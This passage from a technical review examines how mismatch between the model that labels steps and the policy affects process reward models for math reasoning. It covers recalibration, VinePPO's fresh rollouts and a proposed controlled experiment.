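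Completer mismatch can't be the whole cause, because the team's own PRMs also fell short. These PRMs were trained on labels from Qwen completers, one of which was the policy itself, and scored 65.5% with 3 million training samples and 65.9% with 860,000. The best available estimate of the effect of matching comes from comparing the two PRMs that share a Qwen base model, which scored 64.3% with Math-Shepherd's labels and 65.9% with Qwen's. That 1.6-point difference probably overstates the effect, since the Qwen-labelled set had nearly twice as many solutions, written for different problems by different generators.

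The shortfall also depends on how the PRMs are tested. Ding and colleagues ran three of the same four PRMs with the same policy on four benchmarks, but scored each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores. The two RLHFlow PRMs got 68.7% and 69.0%, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels got 68.3%. All three were within half a point of majority vote, which got 68.7%.

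The worst result in the table has a completer and a policy from the same family. Xie and colleagues labelled solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and used the PRM with the general 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy was 71.5%, compared with 72.7% for the policy's single greedy solution (written by always taking the most likely next word). The team then filtered the labels with a judge model, which raised accuracy to 74.7%, and let the PRM revise them, which raised it to 75.9%, just above majority vote. The completer and the policy stayed the same throughout. Most of the original shortfall could therefore be fixed without changing the completer, and may have had another cause.

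### Labels from the policy's own rollouts

The most direct way to remove the policy gap is to have the policy label its own solutions. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this for a version of Google's PaLM 2 model in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They had first trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and found it largely ineffective. Even plain best-of-N exploited it, picking solutions that scored high but were often not good. They suspected that the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K were too different from PaLM 2's.

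They then sampled 16 solutions per question from their policy and took 16 rollouts from every step, using the same model and prompt throughout. They trained the PRM on the soft labels with cross-entropy. It beat an outcome reward model in best-of-N, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. The procedure takes a lot of compute because it has to be repeated for each new policy. With 12,000 training questions and eight steps per solution, it takes about 25 million rollouts each time.

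The switch from PRM800K changed the writer of the solutions, the source of the labels and the type of label at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered. The team blames unfamiliar solutions, which would make the problem a fitting error. Matching the completer to the policy would not have been enough to fix that if GPT-4 had still written the solutions. PRM800K also worked reasonably well with the Llama and Qwen policies in tests by Ding and colleagues, so a PRM trained on GPT-4's solutions can sometimes work for other policies.

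Snell and colleagues got their best results by ranking solutions on the last step's score, where the policy gap is zero. This uses the PRM like an outcome reward model, but it still outperformed one. They suggest that learning to score every step may mainly give the model a better internal representation of the solution. If so, labels from another completer might have had the same effect, but they didn't test this.

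Even with labels from the policy itself, the PRM became unreliable under heavy search. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N with only a few generated solutions per problem, but its advantage shrank as that number grew, and it often did worse than best-of-N. On the two easiest of five difficulty levels, accuracy fell as the search grew. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long.

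Search does this because it selects steps with high scores, and some scores are high by mistake. Suppose all the candidate steps have a true value of 0.5, and the PRM's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best score will average about 0.60 among 4 candidates and about 0.73 among 64, even though the chosen step is no better than the others. Searching over more candidates therefore increases fitting error on the steps the program uses, and better-matched labels don't prevent this.

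Search also makes the policy that finishes the solution differ from the one that produced the labels, even when the model is the same. The team's labels estimate how often PaLM 2 succeeds when it samples freely to the end, but beam search keeps choosing among the later steps. PaLM 2 with search may therefore succeed more often from a prefix than PaLM 2 alone.

Training a new PRM for each policy takes so much computation that most people use an existing one. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) tested this on a MATH sample and on AIME problems, and found that the best way to use computation at test time depends heavily on the policy, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. With a suitable PRM and test-time method, a policy with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on the MATH sample. The paper also reports that PRMs generalise poorly from one policy to another, so a short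 trial with the new policy is a better guide to how a PRM will perform than a published average.

### Recalibrating a PRM for a new policy

Another option, which takes less compute, is to keep the PRM and adjust its scores. *Know What You Don't Know* used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller PRM that Zhang and colleagues released, to forecast the success of six policies. Each policy generated its own solutions and eight rollouts from each prefix, and the researchers compared the PRM's scores with the rollouts' success rates. They then fine-tuned a small part of the PRM on rollouts of this kind from 500 MATH training problems.

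The table gives the expected calibration error before and after. This is the average gap, across bins of similar scores, between the mean score and the actual success rate, so 0.28 means the scores are off by about 28 percentage points on average. R1 refers to models that DeepSeek trained to reason at length by imitating its larger R1 model.

| Policy | MATH sample, before | MATH sample, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
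|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 |

Nearly all of the error before recalibration was overestimation. The paper concludes that overestimation is worse for weaker policies, and the MATH results support this. On AIME the order is nearly reversed, with the smallest error for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the largest for R1-Qwen-7B, which solves far more of the problems. Perhaps the weak model's attempts at AIME problems are so obviously bad that even a PRM that tends to overestimate gives them low scores, while the R1 models write wrong solutions that look convincing. Because each policy wrote its own prefixes, these figures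 combine fitting error with the effect of the policy gap, and the two can't be separated.

Much of the overestimation also doesn't show that the PRM judges steps badly. Zhang and colleagues trained it to recognise correct steps, so it should give a correct step a high score even if a weak policy can't complete the solution from there. That score is wrong only as a prediction of whether the policy will reach the right answer.

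Recalibration trains the PRM directly on $V^{\pi}$, so it reduces the whole error without having to separate the two parts. The new version predicts three quantiles of the success rate (the 10%, 50% and 90% points) instead of one number. For a quantile $\beta$, a prediction $r$ and an observed success rate $\tilde{p}$, the loss is

$$\beta \max(0,\ \tilde{p} - r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\ r - \tilde{p})$$

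At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction down to a level that the true rate should exceed about 90% of the time. With eight solutions per problem and ten steps per solution, the data require about 320,000 rollouts for each policy, under 2% of the 21 million estimated earlier for a set the size of Math-Shepherd's.

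Simpler methods that rescale all scores by one rule need even less training, but they keep the PRM's ranking of prefixes (apart from ties), so they can't correct it when the new policy succeeds more often from a lower-ranked prefix. They often worked for Llama-3.2-1B, where the PRM's scores were too high nearly everywhere, but typically failed on AIME.

The very low errors on AIME are less impressive than they look because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of those problems. A PRM that always predicted zero would be almost perfectly calibrated on them but useless for choosing between steps. The paper warns that binned measures can give a good score to a model that always makes the same prediction.

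The researchers also used the scores to decide how many solutions to generate, which shows what a policy gap can cost in practice. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a chance $C$ of at least one success is

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $C = 0.99$, this rounds up to 7 attempts when $p$ is 0.5 and 44 when it is 0.1. Before any solution exists, the PRM's only input is the question, so the original PRM set the same budget for all six policies. On the MATH sample, that budget averaged about one attempt. The recalibrated PRM allowed an average of 41 attempts for Llama-3.2-1B and 15 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, out of a maximum of 64.

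Llama-3.2-1B solved 22.8% of the problems with the original budget, 46.2% with the recalibrated one and 47.6% with all 64 attempts. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the figures were 79.9%, 83.7% and 85.4%. The weaker policy lost much more when the budget wasn't adjusted for the model answering. The original PRM still picked the final solution in each case, so this experiment shows that recalibration improves forecasts, but not that it improves the choice between solutions.

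### Fresh rollouts during training

In reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, so labels that matched it at the start gradually go out of date. The limit on the difference between two completers' values gives a rough idea of how fast. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality,

$$\left|V^{\mu}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\mu(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\right)}$$

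where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' continuations are. A divergence of 0.02 keeps the policy gap to at most 0.1. But the divergence adds up over the whole continuation. If the models differ by an average of only 0.001 per token, a 500-token continuation brings the total to 0.5, and the gap could be as large as 0.5. The actual gap may be far smaller, but a team can't assume so just because each update was small.

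*VinePPO* (2024) avoids stale labels by estimating step values afresh during training. It modifies proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm in which a second network learns to predict the policy's value, and these predictions are used to estimate which steps helped. VinePPO replaces the predictions with new rollouts. From each step of a training solution, the current policy generates several completions, and their success rate becomes the value estimate. This is easy with text because a program can restart a language model from any prefix, whereas many other reinforcement learning settings don't allow a return to an earlier state.

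VinePPO's rollout estimates come from the policy being trained and don't pass through a process reward model, so their only error is sampling error. VinePPO compared these estimates and a value network's predictions with reference values for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH problems, and found bias only in the network's predictions. The network had been trained alongside the policy throughout, so regular retraining doesn't guarantee accurate values.

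Sampling error matters here because training depends on the change in value from one step to the next. As shown earlier, when values are near one half, estimating this change with eight rollouts from each of the two prefixes gives a standard error of about 0.25. Training averages out some of this error. The rollouts are also used only for the current update, whereas a PRM can score any number of new solutions after one round of labelling.

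A value model that takes the policy as an input would be a compromise. *Know What You Don't Know* points out that success depends on the model and the inference method, but an ordinary PRM receives neither as input. *V0*, described earlier, represents the policy by a record of its past results, but it predicts success only from the start of a problem. Extending it to partial solutions would require training on rollouts from many policies, though each new policy might then need only a short record.

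### A test that changes only the completer

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the completer. A clean test would label the same prefixes with each of two completers, using the same number of rollouts, and then train the same base model on each set of labels with the same loss. A third model should write the solutions that the prefixes come from, so that neither completer has the advantage of continuing its own text.

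*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* uses most of this design. It relabelled the same 80,000 Math-Shepherd solutions by several rules and trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of labels. But it varied the labelling rule and used the same 8-billion-parameter model for the main labels. A clean test would keep the rule fixed and vary the labelling model.

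One of their rules adds a second completer. Following Setlur and colleagues, who reward a step partly for the progress it brings to a different policy, the rule adds the change in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate to the usual soft label. Accuracy on a 500-problem MATH sample rose from 45.4% to 47.2%, or nine problems. The rule and the completers changed together, so either or both could explain the gain. The result is still a reason not to assume that the best completer for a policy is always the policy itself.

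The two PRMs should then each serve both models as policies. Write $S_{AB}$ for the accuracy when completer A made the labels and model B is the policy. The benefit of matching is

$$\frac{(S_{AA} + S_{BB}) - (S_{AB} + S_{BA})}{2}$$

If A's labels are simply better, both policies do better with A's PRM, and this figure stays near zero. It is positive if the two policies do better on average with their own labels. A comparison with one policy, such as Zhang and colleagues', can't distinguish these cases.

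Beam search would be a better test than best-of-N, since the policy gap can affect every choice between unfinished solutions. The test also needs many problems. If two PRMs lead to different results on 10% of problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.4 points with 500 problems and 0.45 with 5,000. Many of the differences in this section are smaller than 1.4 points.

Researchers could measure the policy gap without training a PRM. With 64 rollouts by each of two models from the same prefix, the standard error of the difference in their values is at most 0.09. A thousand prefixes would take 128,000 rollouts, less than half of what recalibration needs for one policy. Using several prefixes from each problem would also show how often the two models' values clearly rank those prefixes differently. If this is rare, labels from almost any competent completer will rank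 steps well enough for a new policy, and only forecasts will need fresh rollouts.
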